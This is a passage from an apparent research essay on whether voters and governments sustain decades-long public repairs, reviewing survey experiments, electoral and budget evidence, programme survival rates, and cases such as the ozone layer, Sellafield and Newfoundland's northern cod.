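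A respondent who picks Policy A may dislike waiting or may care more about health. But across more than 11,000 randomly assembled policies, those with distant benefits were on average as costly, as certain and as popular with experts as those with early benefits. The researchers could therefore estimate the effect of delay by comparing how often people chose each kind.

Policies with benefits after 5–10 years were no less popular than policies with benefits within two years. Since Finnish elections come every four or five years, this is direct evidence against a drop in support when benefits arrive after the next election, at least when the question is hypothetical. Moving the benefits to 20–30 years reduced the chance that people chose a policy by 3.7 percentage points, while a significant tax increase reduced it by about 19 points.

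A small tax increase barely changed support for a policy when the benefits were near, but lowered it by about seven points when they were 20–30 years away. Finns seemed willing to wait or to pay a little, but less willing to do both, which is less encouraging for slow repairs. The result only just reached statistical significance, and the researchers tested many combinations, so it could be due to chance.

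Barnfield (2024), in *Policy discounting across and beyond the lifespan*, tested much longer delays on 2,405 people in Britain in April 2023. Each respondent made eight choices between policies that would save between 500 and 100,000 British lives. Half the respondents read how many years away the benefits were, from 10 to 100. The others read whether the benefits would arrive within their lifetime, shortly after it or long after it.

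People were 8 points less likely to choose a policy whose benefits came shortly after their death than one whose benefits came within their lifetime, and 14 points less likely if the benefits came long after their death. People aged 55 and over were 10 points less likely to choose a policy if its benefits were 30 years away rather than 10, and 32 points less likely if they were 100 years away. Delay may have had a larger effect than in Finland partly because the British policies had only four features, so people had fewer other features to consider.

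Barnfield found no especially large fall in support at the end of the respondent's own life, despite expecting one. For the oldest group, delaying the benefits from 30 years to 50 reduced support about as much as delaying them from 10 to 30, although most of these people could expect to be dead within 30 years. Parents and people without children answered alike. Respondents also much preferred saving 100,000 lives in the far future to saving 500 in their own lifetime.

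These answers are evidence against the idea that people stop supporting a repair once they realise they will not live to see it finished. They do not show whether support weakens as the people who remember a lost service die, because none of the participants had lost anything.

### Doubting the benefit or disliking the wait

The best-known attempt to separate the explanations is *Does Timing Matter?* (Jacobs and Matthews 2008), in which 1,067 American adults read a short brief about Social Security, the public pension scheme. The brief described a reform that would raise taxes and cut benefits slightly now to avoid much larger tax rises and cuts later. Each respondent read that the scheme would otherwise run into trouble in 5, 10 or 40 years, with the number of years assigned at random.

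A majority of respondents opposed the reform on each of three questions, which Jacobs and Matthews combined into a scale of support from 0 to 1. Support was 0.10 lower when the trouble was 40 years away than when it was 5 years away. About half of that drop came between 5 and 10 years, and the difference between 10 and 40 years was small enough to be due to chance. Jacobs and Matthews compared the whole effect to that of having a college degree or being ten years older.

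The 40-year version probably tested a delay shorter than 40 years. When Jacobs and Matthews later asked when the trouble would start, the median answer in this group was 20 years. Many participants evidently did not believe what they had been told, so the experiment may understate how much a 40-year delay matters to people who believe it.

Respondents also gave little weight to the return on their sacrifice. When the promised benefit was the same at every delay, the return fell from about 15% a year in the 5-year version to about 2% in the 40-year version. In other versions, Jacobs and Matthews increased the benefit with the delay to keep the return constant, but this made no detectable difference. A government may therefore struggle to win support for a slow repair by promising more at the end. Barnfield's respondents, however, did respond strongly to the number of lives saved, perhaps because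 lives are easier to compare than streams of taxes and pensions.

The evidence on distrust comes from a question about whether the government wastes tax money. Among people who thought it wasted a lot, willingness to pay for the reform was 18 points lower on a 100-point scale when the benefits were 40 years away instead of five. Delay had no detectable effect among the others, which suggests that people who trust the government with money are not impatient.

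This result is uncertain for several reasons. It comes from the respondents who had read no reassurance that the reform would work, and from the one question that asked about paying. The pattern did not appear on the standard three-question scale of political trust. Only 19 respondents gave the most trusting answer, so the "trusting" group consisted mainly of people who thought the government wasted some of their money. Jacobs and Matthews also could not assign trust at random, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

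A second survey wave strengthened the case. Jacobs and Matthews (2012), in *Why Do Citizens Discount the Future?*, combined the two waves and concluded that much of the bias towards the present came from doubts about whether policies would work and whether politicians would keep their commitments. They found little evidence of impatience. Their later summary, *Far-sighted policymaking is hard. Here's how to make it easier* (2013), reported that telling people the reform was a "simple matter of bookkeeping" and easy to carry out significantly reduced the effect of delay. This is better evidence than the comparison of trusting and distrustful people, because the reassurance was randomly assigned. But it bears more on uncertainty than on distrust, since politicians can still cancel an easy reform.

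The Finnish experiment did not confirm the role of trust, since the effect of a 20–30-year delay did not differ significantly between people with low and high trust in politicians, parties and parliament. But only 87 respondents had high trust, so the test could have missed a moderate difference. It also did not include questions about wasted money. Finns did prefer policies that were likely to succeed, and they were 5.7 points less likely to choose a policy if the European Union, which they trust less than their own authorities, made the decision. Barnfield also suspected that uncertainty explained the British results, but did not vary how certain the benefits were.

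The experiments support doubt more than impatience as the main cause, but they are less able to separate distrust from other kinds of uncertainty. This is fairly encouraging for a thirty-year repair, because governments can do something about doubt. Jacobs and Matthews (2017), in *Policy Attitudes in Institutional Context*, traced part of this doubt to time inconsistency, which gives citizens reason to wonder whether a government will deliver what it promised. In their follow-up studies, Americans were more willing to pay higher taxes for education and the environment if the law reserved the money for that purpose in a trust fund. They were also much more willing to pay higher fuel taxes for infrastructure if their local government, rather than Congress, oversaw the project. A repair agency with its own fund might gain support in the same way.

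### Judging a whole term by its last year

Voters also judge governments by what has already happened. In American presidential elections, the state of the economy in the election year predicts the result far better than its growth over the whole term. Healy and Lenz (2012), in *Substituting the End for the Whole*, used surveys and experiments to investigate why. Most respondents said they gave roughly equal weight to all four years when judging a president's economic record.

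Healy and Lenz (2014) showed participants graphs of the economy in each year of an unnamed president's term. One graph showed Jimmy Carter's term and another showed Bill Clinton's first. Participants consistently rated Clinton's economy much higher, although Carter's had more total growth, because Clinton's term ended better. When participants also saw the figure for total growth, they no longer gave the last year extra weight.

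Healy and Lenz argued that people want to know about the whole term but cannot easily find that information, so they use the latest news instead without noticing. Government statistics and news reports encourage this habit by concentrating on recent changes. Impatience and distrust do not explain it.

Voters would judge a repair that lasts six terms this way six times. If its costs peak just before an election, voters may punish the government for costs they would have accepted if spread over the term. A ministry could respond by publishing the total work done since the repair began, such as the number of inspectors trained, alongside each year's figures. Healy and Lenz tested only reports of income growth, so it is a guess that this would work for a repair.

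Voters do not always judge a government mainly on its recent performance. *An experimental investigation of voter myopia in economic evaluations* (2021) describes a survey experiment in Turkey, where one party had governed through both good and bad years. Voters' opinions of the party's whole time in office affected their economic voting more than their opinions of its recent performance.

People may also be more short-sighted about the past than about the future. In work published in 2023, researchers asked people in three samples to rate national conditions randomly described as past or future, keeping the subject, information and method of measurement the same. People weighted near and distant conditions much more evenly when they looked ahead, and often showed no bias towards the present. This could explain how voters who approve a long repair in a survey might still vote against the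 government carrying it out.

### Politicians and the bridge

Sheffer, Loewen and Lucas (2023), in *Long-term policymaking and politicians' beliefs about voters*, asked more than 1,500 elected local politicians in Canada to choose between a quick fix and a lasting one. In annual surveys from 2020 to 2022, they asked each politician to imagine a heavily used bridge in very poor repair. The council could patch it within months, which would extend its life by ten years, or build a new bridge that would last at least 60 years. The new bridge would take five years to build, disrupt traffic throughout, and open only after the next election.

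In all three years, a majority chose the new bridge. In 2021 and 2022, Sheffer and colleagues described the disruption more vividly, with long detours and frustrated residents, and support for the new bridge fell by about 12 percentage points. The fall was almost the same among the 629 politicians who answered both versions. The more vivid description may not be the only cause, because the later version also shortened the emergency repairs from four months to ten weeks, and the researchers used the two versions in different years instead of assigning them at random.

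Politicians with an election approaching were no more likely to choose the quick fix than those with years to go. This is some evidence against the electoral version of the horizon test, though Sheffer and colleagues gave several possible explanations. Canadian local politicians usually win re-election, so they may have little to fear. They may also think voters will forgive roadworks but not, for example, a tax rise. And since the researchers measured the distance to the election in years, they could have missed a change in politicians' choices in the last few weeks.

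Politicians' beliefs about voters mattered more. In 2022, Sheffer and colleagues asked politicians to place voters on a scale from 0 (focused on the short term) to 10 (focused on the long term). 48% chose a number below the midpoint and 35% chose one above it. Politicians who thought voters focused on the short term were 16 percentage points less likely to choose the new bridge than those who thought voters looked further ahead. This is a correlation, and politicians who prefer quick fixes may justify that preference by attributing it to voters.

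Politicians outside Canadian councils also hold low opinions of voters. King's College London's *Politicians hold pessimistic view of voters' capabilities* describes interviews and surveys with national and regional politicians in several countries. The researchers found that the politicians' beliefs about voters were "strikingly similar" even where institutions were very different.

If these politicians underestimate voters, some repairs may fail because ministers expect voters to punish them when they would not. The Finnish results offer some support for this, since voters there accepted a wait of 5–10 years without complaint. But Healy and Lenz's work suggests that pessimistic politicians could be right about how people vote even if they are wrong about what people want, and a politician who wants to stay in office has more reason to care about how people vote.

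### Approving a repair and continuing it

Nobody in these experiments had to pay for the tax rises they accepted or the hypothetical bridges they chose to build. People may also give the answer that makes them look responsible. Conjoint experiments reduce this second problem, because respondents can always point to some other feature as the reason for their choice, but the choices are still hypothetical.

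The delays are also short compared with the time many repairs take. The bridge would have opened in five years, and the longest delay in the Finnish experiment was 20–30 years. Barnfield's experiment included delays well beyond a generation, but its policies were described in a few lines of text that didn't cover what would happen in the meantime.

That omission matters for the continuation probability because the voters in these policy experiments judged proposals that had not yet begun, and the politicians considered a bridge that nobody had started to rebuild. A voter in the twelfth year of a thirty-year repair faces a different decision. Political opponents may have started the work, some of the money has been spent, and something more urgent may have come up. Past spending might make people more willing to continue, or slow progress might persuade them that the plan has failed.

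Hardship may also reduce support. *Why Poverty in the Present Matters for Intergenerational Concern* reports that, in a survey of 123,502 people in 34 countries, those who placed themselves higher on the social ladder felt a greater obligation to make sacrifices for future lives. If being worse off weakens this sense of obligation, a loss that makes a country poorer would also make its people less willing to pay for a long repair.

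Researchers could use the same conjoint method to test directly whether people would continue a repair already under way. They would vary how many years remained, how much the country had spent, which party had begun the work and whether the last target had been met. Respondents would choose between funding the next five years and stopping.

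## What votes, budgets and laws show about political short-termism

Elections and budgets show how voters and governments behave when real money is at stake, which survey answers do not. Researchers can also use records of public programmes to count how many survived and estimate the probability that a programme will continue.

### Relief wins votes and preparedness does not

Governments invest in preparing for natural disasters often enough for researchers to study how voters respond. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compared preparedness with disaster relief, using election results, federal spending and disaster damage for US counties across the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. Relief included payments to farmers for lost crops and grants for clearing debris, while preparedness included flood defences, firefighter training and earthquake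 plans. Between 1985 and 2004, disasters caused an average of $16.5 billion of damage a year. The federal government spent $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

Places that often flood receive more money and may also vote differently, so a simple comparison of counties would be misleading. Healy and Malhotra controlled for each county's lasting characteristics, each election's national swing, local damage and the party's previous result. They then tested whether the president's party did better than usual in counties that had received more money than usual.

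Healy and Malhotra found that raising disaster relief from $1 to $10 per person in a county gained the president's party about 0.77 percentage points of the vote there, at a cost of roughly $27,000 per extra vote. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect on votes, and they could rule out an effect as large as that of relief.

Healy and Malhotra also estimated the value of preparedness spending. A 1% increase in this spending over two election cycles reduced damage in the following cycle by 0.105%. Damage averaged $47.0 billion per cycle, so the saving was $49.4 million. The extra spending was 1% of $670 million, or $6.7 million, so each dollar saved about $7.37 within a single cycle. Assuming 4% interest and 6% depreciation a year, they valued all the future savings from that dollar at about $15. This is an average over the projects the government chose to fund. The next project would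 probably save less, because governments tend to do the most urgent work first.

The evidence does not fit well with the idea that voters fail to reward preparedness spending because its benefits come too late for them to notice. About 45% of that spending went to projects that began and ended within one presidential term, and voters did not reward those either. Spending in the year before an election also had about the same effect as spending over the previous three years.

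Who received the money mattered more. Voters rewarded relief paid directly to recipients such as farmers and households, but not relief for shared purposes such as clearing debris. Healy and Malhotra could not tell whether voters would reward preparedness money paid directly to individuals, because only 0.4% of preparedness money was paid that way.

Rebuilding an institution comes after a loss, as relief does, but its benefits are shared. If voters treat a restored bridge inspectorate as they treated debris clearance, a government will gain no votes from it, even if the work takes only three years. The electoral version of the horizon test would then use the wrong cutoff, because finishing before the election would not help.

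Public concern can also fade before a repair is complete. After Hurricane Betsy flooded New Orleans in 1965, the federal government expanded its work on the city's levees. Healy and Malhotra report that the completion date slipped from 1978 to 1991 and then to 2008, so the levees were still unfinished when Hurricane Katrina struck in 2005. In late 2006, 30% of residents named repairing the levees, pumps and floodwalls as one of their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2% of the city's voters named flood protection as their top concern. The fall is exaggerated because the first figure counts people's top two priorities and the second counts only their top concern, but this difference probably doesn't account for most of it.

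### How long voters remember

Even when voters reward a government, they may not do so for long. *How Lasting Is Voter Gratitude?* (Bechtel and Hainmueller, 2011) measured how quickly the reward faded after the Elbe flood of August 2002, the worst in modern German history. The flood came about a month before a federal election that many people expected Chancellor Gerhard Schröder's Social Democrats (SPD) to lose. The government sent about 45,000 soldiers to the flooded areas and created a €7.1 billion relief fund, and many voters there had received money by polling day.

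Bechtel and Hainmueller compared the 29 affected electoral districts with the other 270. Between 1994 and 1998, the SPD's share of the vote had risen by the same amount in both groups, so they assumed the two groups would have kept moving together without the flood. Between 1998 and 2002, the SPD lost about 3 percentage points in the unaffected districts and gained about 4 in the affected ones. They took the 7-point difference as their estimate of the reward. By 2005 it had shrunk to about 2 points, and by 2009 it was too small to distinguish reliably from zero.

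The SPD's gains shrank with distance from the flooded rivers, even within eastern states. This suggests that the flood contributed to the gains, rather than only some other issue that mattered more to easterners, who lived in all but two of the affected districts. The main alternative explanation was Schröder's opposition to war in Iraq, but in August 2002 about 1% of eastern respondents named Iraq among the three most important problems, compared with about 15% for the flood.

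Bechtel and Hainmueller regard their result as an upper bound on how long gratitude lasts, because the help was generous, highly visible and delivered just before an election. Slow repairs rarely have any of these advantages. Bechtel and Hainmueller conclude that electoral rewards alone are poorly suited to problems that need decades of less visible work.

Voters' memory of the economy seems to fade at a similar rate. *The effect of economic changes on voters' choices* (Bailey, 2021) used data on individual voters in 34 countries to estimate how quickly the effect of economic change on support for the government declines as the period considered gets longer, and found a half-life of about 1.4 years.

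In the first version of the preprint *What's the Half-Life of the Economic Vote?* (2021), Bailey wrote that the effect is almost gone after seven years. Bailey changed this to five years in a revision posted four days later, and gave five again in a summary the following month. The difference matters little because, at a constant half-life of 1.4 years, 8% of the effect would remain after five years and 3% after seven, and either could be called "almost gone". About 23% would remain after three years, close to the quarter of its reward that the SPD kept in 2005. This match may be a coincidence, because gratitude for a single act of relief is different from a response to economic growth.

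The early years of a term still matter even when voters have short memories. Bailey found that growth over the previous five years still affected votes, because economies usually grow more over longer periods and the larger total makes up for the weaker effect of each unit of growth. A repair that improves a service every year might keep its support in the same way, but one that delivers nothing until the end could not.

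In *When evaluating a president's economic performance, voters look across their entire record*, Hellwig and Marinova (2016) doubted that voters favour the recent past at all. In March 2012, they asked 1,044 Americans how the economy had changed, choosing at random whether to ask about the past year or the whole of Barack Obama's presidency so far. Judgments of both periods influenced how people intended to vote. Of those asked about the past year, 47% were right about the unemployment trend, compared with 60% of those asked about the whole presidency. This conflicts with Healy and Lenz's explanation that voters rely on the latest year because they know more about it, although one survey before one election isn't conclusive.

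### Election timing, electoral safety and shared power

Governments sometimes make policy investments with no prospect of reward. In *The Conditionality of Political Short-Termism*, Ogami (2024) reviewed 57 empirical and experimental studies to find out when they do.

The evidence on election timing is mixed. Ogami cites Fankhauser and colleagues, who found that democracies pass fewer climate laws in election years, and Stef and Ashta, who found that ruling parties in 125 countries produced fewer environmental laws in the year before a legislative election. But Garmann found no effect of election years on carbon dioxide emissions in rich countries. McAlexander and Urpelainen found that members of the US House of Representatives from both parties were more likely to vote for environmental policies as an election approached.

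Part of the disagreement may come from what the researchers measured. A government can easily delay a law until after an election, but a country's emissions respond slowly to government action. If politicians only postpone costly decisions, a repair that would have taken 30 years might take 31. Election-year delays would seriously threaten the repair only if they led governments to abandon it.

Electoral safety seems to matter more than the date of the election. A party that expects to win comfortably can lose a few votes over a costly policy and still win. Ogami cites Jacobs's case studies of pension reform in Canada, Germany, Britain and the United States, which support this explanation. Ogami also cites work by Finnegan that links weaker electoral competition to higher petrol taxes in rich democracies. But House Republicans who had won narrowly were more likely to support environmental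 measures at election time, presumably because those measures were popular in their districts.

Governments also invest more where parties share power. Where coalitions or minority governments are common, a party in office can expect to keep some influence even if it later loses votes, so it has less reason to fear that its successors will undo its work. Ogami reports that Swedish local politicians who saw little risk of reversal were less likely to think that policy investments conflicted with winning elections. This fits Harstad and Kessler's model, in which a party discounts the future less if it is more likely to hold power later.

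Employers and trade unions can also share in decisions, which lets a government negotiate compensation with those who stand to lose. In Germany, a commission of interested groups agreed to end coal use by 2038 in return for large payments to the affected regions and companies.

Most of this evidence is correlational, and countries where parties share power differ from others in many ways. Much of it also concerns whether governments adopt a policy, which is easier than maintaining it for 30 years. For a long repair, shared power is probably more useful than electoral safety, because a party that helped design the repair may defend it while in opposition or in a later coalition. A safe majority protects the work only while the same party governs.

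### What governments cut when money is short

A repair can lose its funding even if no party opposes it. In *Austerity and the path of least resistance*, Jacques (2021) used budget data from 17 rich countries between 1980 and 2014 to study what governments cut when they tried to reduce their deficits. According to Ogami's summary, the share of spending that went to physical investment, including infrastructure and research, fell during austerity. Spending on education, childcare and help for unemployed people to find work held up better. Jacques argues that governments under pressure protect spending that benefits voters soon. Postponing a bridge, by contrast, may inconvenience nobody for years.

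Bamba and colleagues (2019) found a similar pattern in 53 developed and emerging countries between 1980 and 2011. Austerity reduced government investment relative to day-to-day consumption, especially when debt was high. The evidence on education is less consistent. Ogami also cites a study by Seidl in which bad economic conditions made it harder for governments to invest in knowledge, including education.

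Governments have reason to look for cuts that voters won't notice. According to *Austerity erodes the governments that impose it*, a post on the newsletter heimbergecon, a government's approval falls by about 1.6 percentage points within a year of austerity measures worth 1% of national income. Most of the fall comes from weaker growth and employment. A government already losing support this way will not want to lose more by closing schools.

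If Jacques's pattern holds for repairs, austerity does less damage than it might, because the repairs most exposed to cuts would be physical ones, such as embankments, which usually survive a pause well. Training programmes, which are more fragile, would be better protected. Research is the worrying exception, because it loses funding during austerity and a broken-up team is hard to reassemble.

But programs under the same budget heading can differ in how much political support they have. Jacques's explanation implies that governments protect education because parents and students benefit soon. A small school for bridge inspectors, whose graduates will do their most valuable work in ten years, may be part of the education budget but have few voters to defend it.

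### How many programmes survive

The political scientists Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell found that American federal programmes were cut, altered and eliminated at high rates, contrary to the common claim that government programmes never die. Their research covered all 2,059 programmes established between 1971 and 2003, according to UChicago News' *Harris School professors study the lifespan of legislation*. These changes were more frequent when control of Congress passed from one party to the other, and eliminations rose sharply in Ronald Reagan's first year as president.

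Eric Patashnik, another political scientist, summarised the findings in a conversation published by the Niskanen Center, an American think tank. Programmes are most vulnerable in the first ten years after enactment, when each has a 4–5% chance per year of ending or changing substantially.

These yearly risks imply a range of probabilities that a programme will continue. The table assumes five-year terms and counts any termination or major change as a break. The 1% risk for older programmes is an assumption, used to show how much the chance of continuing would rise if programmes became safer with age.

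| Yearly risk of a break | Chance of lasting one term | Chance of lasting 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| 5% throughout | 77% | 21% |
| 4% throughout | 82% | 29% |
| 4.5% for ten years, then 1% | 79%, later 95% | 52% |
| 1% throughout | 95% | 74% |

Changes of party control would lower these figures, though perhaps not by much. If a 4.5% yearly risk doubled in the first year of each term, the chance of lasting the term would fall from 79% to 76%. The continuation probability is therefore plausibly about 0.75 to 0.95. Even at 0.75, a 30-year repair has an 18% chance of running without a break. The record therefore doesn't support the claim that such repairs very probably fail, though it suggests that anyone planning one should expect at least one interruption.

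The range is rough, and the true figure could be higher or lower. Some of the changes that Berry, Burden and Howell counted may have improved a programme or just reorganised it. Programmes may also seem to become safer with age only because the weakest are ended early, in which case a struggling repair would be no safer for having reached its tenth year. The figures also come only from the United States, where the president and both chambers of Congress usually have to agree to repeal a law. A parliamentary government with a firm majority can act faster.

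The most serious problem is that a programme can formally survive while losing much of its content. Scheffler (2024) examined this in the Affordable Care Act, the American health insurance law of 2010. The law is still in force, but Congress and the courts have repealed or scaled back several of its most consequential provisions, some of which never took effect. The government never abandoned the New Orleans levee project, so it would count as a success in a study of survival, but 40 years after Hurricane Betsy the city still did not have the promised protection.

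Some repairs end more abruptly. In the late 1990s, the Federal Emergency Management Agency's Project Impact gave US communities grants of $500,000 or $1 million to prepare for disasters. George W. Bush's new administration cancelled it in February 2001, on the day of an earthquake near Seattle. By some accounts, the scheme helped to limit the damage. Healy and Malhotra found that the Democrats' share of the vote had risen by 1.9 percentage points more in participating counties than elsewhere between 1996 and 2000, but warned that these counties may have differed in other ways. If the scheme did win votes, they went to the Democrats, so the Republican administration that followed had little reason to keep it.

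### Where votes and survey answers disagree

In some respects, people's behaviour matches what they say in surveys. The Finns who accepted a wait of five to ten years and the Canadian politicians who chose the slower bridge gave little sign that the next election limits how far people look ahead. The mixed results on election timing also give little sign of such a limit. Commitment matters in both the surveys and the records of behaviour. Americans were more willing to pay when the law reserved the money for its purpose, and governments seem more willing to invest when they don't expect their successors to reverse the policy.

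The findings conflict most clearly on preparedness. Barnfield's British respondents strongly preferred policies that would save more lives, even in the distant future, yet American voters gave presidents no credit for spending that prevented several times its cost in damage. Information may explain much of the difference. Participants in an experiment read the costs and benefits before choosing, while voters may not know that a levee has been strengthened and cannot see the flood it prevented. Healy and Malhotra found no greater reward for larger projects, which is some evidence against this explanation, but they had no data on news coverage. Voters choosing a president also have many other things to consider.

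Education has fared better in budgets than surveys would suggest. Ogami cites several experiments in which Europeans generally favoured more spending on education, but support dropped sharply if the money had to come from pensions or unemployment benefits. Austerity forces governments to make such choices, yet in Jacques's data education spending held up while infrastructure spending did not. Perhaps governments avoided the conflict by cutting something that neither parents nor pensioners would miss immediately.

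In a referendum, voters judge one policy at a time, as they might in a survey, but their answers have real consequences. In 2006, Californians voted on whether to borrow $4.1 billion for flood control, mostly for levees in the Central Valley. The measure won 64% of the vote, including 67% in Los Angeles County, which would gain little from it directly. Conditions were favourable, since Hurricane Katrina had struck the year before and borrowing postponed much of the cost. Still, the result suggests that a government may find more support for a long repair by asking voters about it separately than by hoping they will reward it at a general election.

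## Public repair projects that have run for decades

The survival rates for American federal programmes cover every kind of programme, not just repairs, so individual cases give a better idea of how a repair can last for a generation or more. Four have long enough records to compare: the ozone layer, Britain's Sellafield nuclear site, the cod off Newfoundland, and te reo Māori, the language of New Zealand's indigenous people. Each repair has taken or will take more than 30 years, so all four losses count as practically irreversible under both versions of the horizon test, even though governments were still working on them in 2025.

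The table counts changes of governing party up to the end of 2025. For the ozone layer, it counts changes in the United States, because no single government is responsible for that repair.

| Repair | Began | Expected end | Changes of governing party | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone layer | 1987 | About 2066 over the Antarctic | 6 (United States) | US$695 million in aid to poorer countries for 2027–2029 |
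| Sellafield | 2005, under the present authority | 2125 | 2 | £136 billion (forecast) |
| Northern cod | 1992 | No agreed date | 3 | C$1.9 billion for the largest aid programme |
| Te reo Māori | 1982 | 2040 for the government's main target | 6 | No single budget |

### The ozone layer

In 1985, scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. The main cause was a group of industrial chemicals, including the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. Two years later, governments adopted the Montreal Protocol, a treaty that limits the production of these chemicals. Rich countries stopped making almost all CFCs by 1996 and poorer countries by 2010.

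The ozone layer recovers only as the chemicals already in the air break down, which takes decades. More of these chemicals are still leaking from old insulation and landfills, according to Axios' *Ozone layer on track for full recovery after UN treaty "success story"* (2025). If current policies continue, ozone should return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO) gives these dates, which come from the 2022 scientific assessment, in *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. The Antarctic repair would therefore take 79 years from the treaty's adoption.

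A single year's ozone hole is a poor guide to progress, so the treaty can't be judged reliably by its latest year, the way many voters judge presidents. The 2025 hole was among the five smallest since 1992, and WMO (2026) reported that the shortage of ozone peaked at 36.7 million tons, against an average of 50.1 million for 1990–2010. But the 2026 hole was the seventh largest since satellite monitoring began in 1979. The Ozone Secretariat, the United Nations office that serves the treaty, attributed this mainly to unusually strong winds around Antarctica, which trapped cold air and prolonged the destruction of ozone.

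Levels of the chemicals are a steadier guide. Over the Antarctic, they have declined by about a third since their peak around 2000, relative to their level before the hole appeared. In *Fingerprinting the recovery of Antarctic ozone*, Wang, Solomon and colleagues (2025) compared the pattern of ozone change across altitudes and months with simulations. Using data up to 2018, they attributed the recovery to the reduction in chemicals with 95% confidence. Governments therefore had to keep to the treaty for about 30 years before scientists could show with this much confidence that it was healing the Antarctic ozone layer.

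#### How much of the work was political

The ozone layer is the standard example of a repair that finishes by itself, but it first needs decades of political work. Governments replaced CFCs partly with chemicals that damage ozone less, and poorer countries have until 2030 to give up almost all of those. By then the phase-outs will have taken 43 years, or about nine five-year terms. If each term had a 90% chance of continuing the work, there would be a 39% chance of getting through nine terms without a break, compared with about 19% for the sixteen terms until 2066.

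The real chances were probably much better, because each step made the next one easier. A refrigerator factory that has switched to new chemicals has little reason to switch back. DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, announced in 1988 that it would stop making them, and could sell the substitutes instead. The treaty also restricted trade with countries that stayed out, which gave them a reason to join. The Reagan administration ratified the treaty, and in 2022 the US Senate approved its latest amendment by 69 votes to 27, with 21 Republicans in favour.

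No country's ozone recovered early, so this repair lacked visible progress that voters might reward. It seems to have survived anyway because it cost each voter little, which fits the Finns being more willing to wait for benefits when they did not also have to pay.

Poorer countries needed money to change their factories, and the treaty's Multilateral Fund provides it. The Ozone Secretariat reported that governments meeting in Kigali in November 2026 agreed on US$695 million for 2027–2029. Of this, $360 million is new money and the rest is left over from earlier years. Governments have to renew the fund every three years, so this part of the repair still depends on repeated political decisions.

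#### What could still delay it

Even the natural part of the recovery needs monitoring. In 2018, a team led by the atmospheric scientist Stephen Montzka reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising since about 2012. Other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions had fallen again by 2019. Nobody would have noticed the breach without instruments that measure the air. Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026) reports a WMO warning that the ability to track the long-term recovery is disappearing. Governments meeting in Kigali discussed new monitoring stations, particularly in the Global South, but could not agree on how to run them.

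A gap in the treaty is causing more damage than negotiators expected. The treaty exempts ozone-depleting chemicals that factories use as raw material for other products. Negotiators assumed that only 0.5% would escape and that production would decline. In *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer*, Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) put the typical loss at 3.6% of production. Use of these raw materials rose by 163% between 2000 and 2024, according to Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026), which quotes the same study. If losses continue at this rate, the ozone layer over the middle latitudes could recover seven years later (range: six to eleven).

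A seven-year delay is modest for a repair this long, and governments can still close the gap. The treaty's scientific panel reviews the evidence every four years, which gives governments a regular way to find such problems. Hundreds of experts contributed to the newest review, according to *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026), a page from NOAA, the American ocean and atmosphere agency. The full review is due at the end of 2026.

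### Sellafield

Sellafield, on the coast of north-west England, made plutonium for Britain's nuclear weapons in the 1950s and later reprocessed spent fuel from power stations. The government considers the risk at some of the site's old buildings "intolerable", according to World Nuclear News' *Sellafield not achieving value for money, says public auditor*. Since 2005 the site has belonged to the Nuclear Decommissioning Authority (NDA), a public body responsible for 17 nuclear sites.

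The National Audit Office's *Decommissioning Sellafield* (2024) reports the Nuclear Decommissioning Authority's forecast that the last building will come down in 2125 and that the work will cost £136 billion in 2023–24 prices. Sellafield spent £2.7 billion in 2023–24 and earned £0.8 billion. The years from 2005 to 2125 span 24 five-year terms of government. If each government had a 95% chance of continuing the work, the chance that all 24 would do so is only 29%.

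That calculation probably underestimates Sellafield's chances because it treats the site like any other programme. A government that stopped funding a school of bridge inspectors might be out of office before anyone noticed the effects. At Sellafield, workers have to guard nuclear material, maintain old structures and contain radioactive water every day, and one of the old waste silos is already leaking into the ground. A minister who stopped the funding could face an accident within months. The final benefit is a century away, but each year's work also prevents harm that year, so even a minister who thinks only about the next election has reason to continue.

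This reason is stronger for keeping the site safe than for cleaning it up. A government could pay for guards and maintenance while postponing the expensive work of emptying the buildings, and the record of delays suggests that a project can survive this way without advancing much. Salisbury CND's *Sellafield* (2025) reproduces a parliamentary report in which the chair of the Committee of Public Accounts stated that nine major projects were a combined 165 months behind schedule in 2018. Four of them have since slipped by another 58 to 129 months each, or roughly one to two full parliaments. The estimated cost of the whole clean-up has risen by 18.8% since March 2019.

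The estimates are still rising. In February 2026 the government added £29 billion to the future costs recorded in the NDA's accounts, according to a summary of a memorandum to parliament in Beyond the Vote (2026). The increase reflects a review of the Sellafield plan and a higher estimate for the underground site where Britain intends to bury its waste. Technical difficulty may explain more of these overruns than politics does, since nobody kept good records of what went into some of the buildings.

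The Nuclear Decommissioning Authority's *Annual Report and Accounts 2024 to 2025* records that workers are now removing waste from all four of the most hazardous old ponds and silos for the first time. It took the authority 20 years to reach this point.

#### A legal duty without a fund

The Energy Act 2004 requires the Nuclear Decommissioning Authority (NDA) to decommission its sites, a duty the authority restates in *The NDA group Strategy Effective from March 2026* (2026). Under the legal planning cycle described in its *NDA Business Plan 2026 to 2029*, the authority must have a strategy covering more than 100 years, consults the public on it every five years, and publishes a plan for the next three years. Each new government therefore inherits a list of tasks that others have already justified. It can change the list, but it does not have to decide from scratch whether to clean up Sellafield.

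The funding for the clean-up is less secure than the duty to carry it out. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Statement of Nuclear Decommissioning Funding Account 2025-26* (2026) describes the government as committed to paying for the work, but the account is notional and contains no savings. The NDA draws its money from the Consolidated Fund, the government's general account. Parliament can therefore vote for less in any year, and the main protection against a cut is the danger it would create.

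### Northern cod

The cod off Newfoundland and southern Labrador once supported one of the largest fisheries in the world. Boats caught more than 800,000 tonnes in 1968, the peak year. By the early 1990s the stock had collapsed. On 2 July 1992 the Canadian fisheries minister, John Crosbie, closed the fishery, which put about 30,000 people out of work.

Crosbie announced a two-year closure, so at the time the loss would have passed the electoral version of the horizon test, but the moratorium lasted almost 32 years. Any rule that relies on such forecasts can fail this way. The false forecast may also have helped, because people who would have fought a 30-year closure might have accepted a two-year one, and many had left the industry by the time they knew better.

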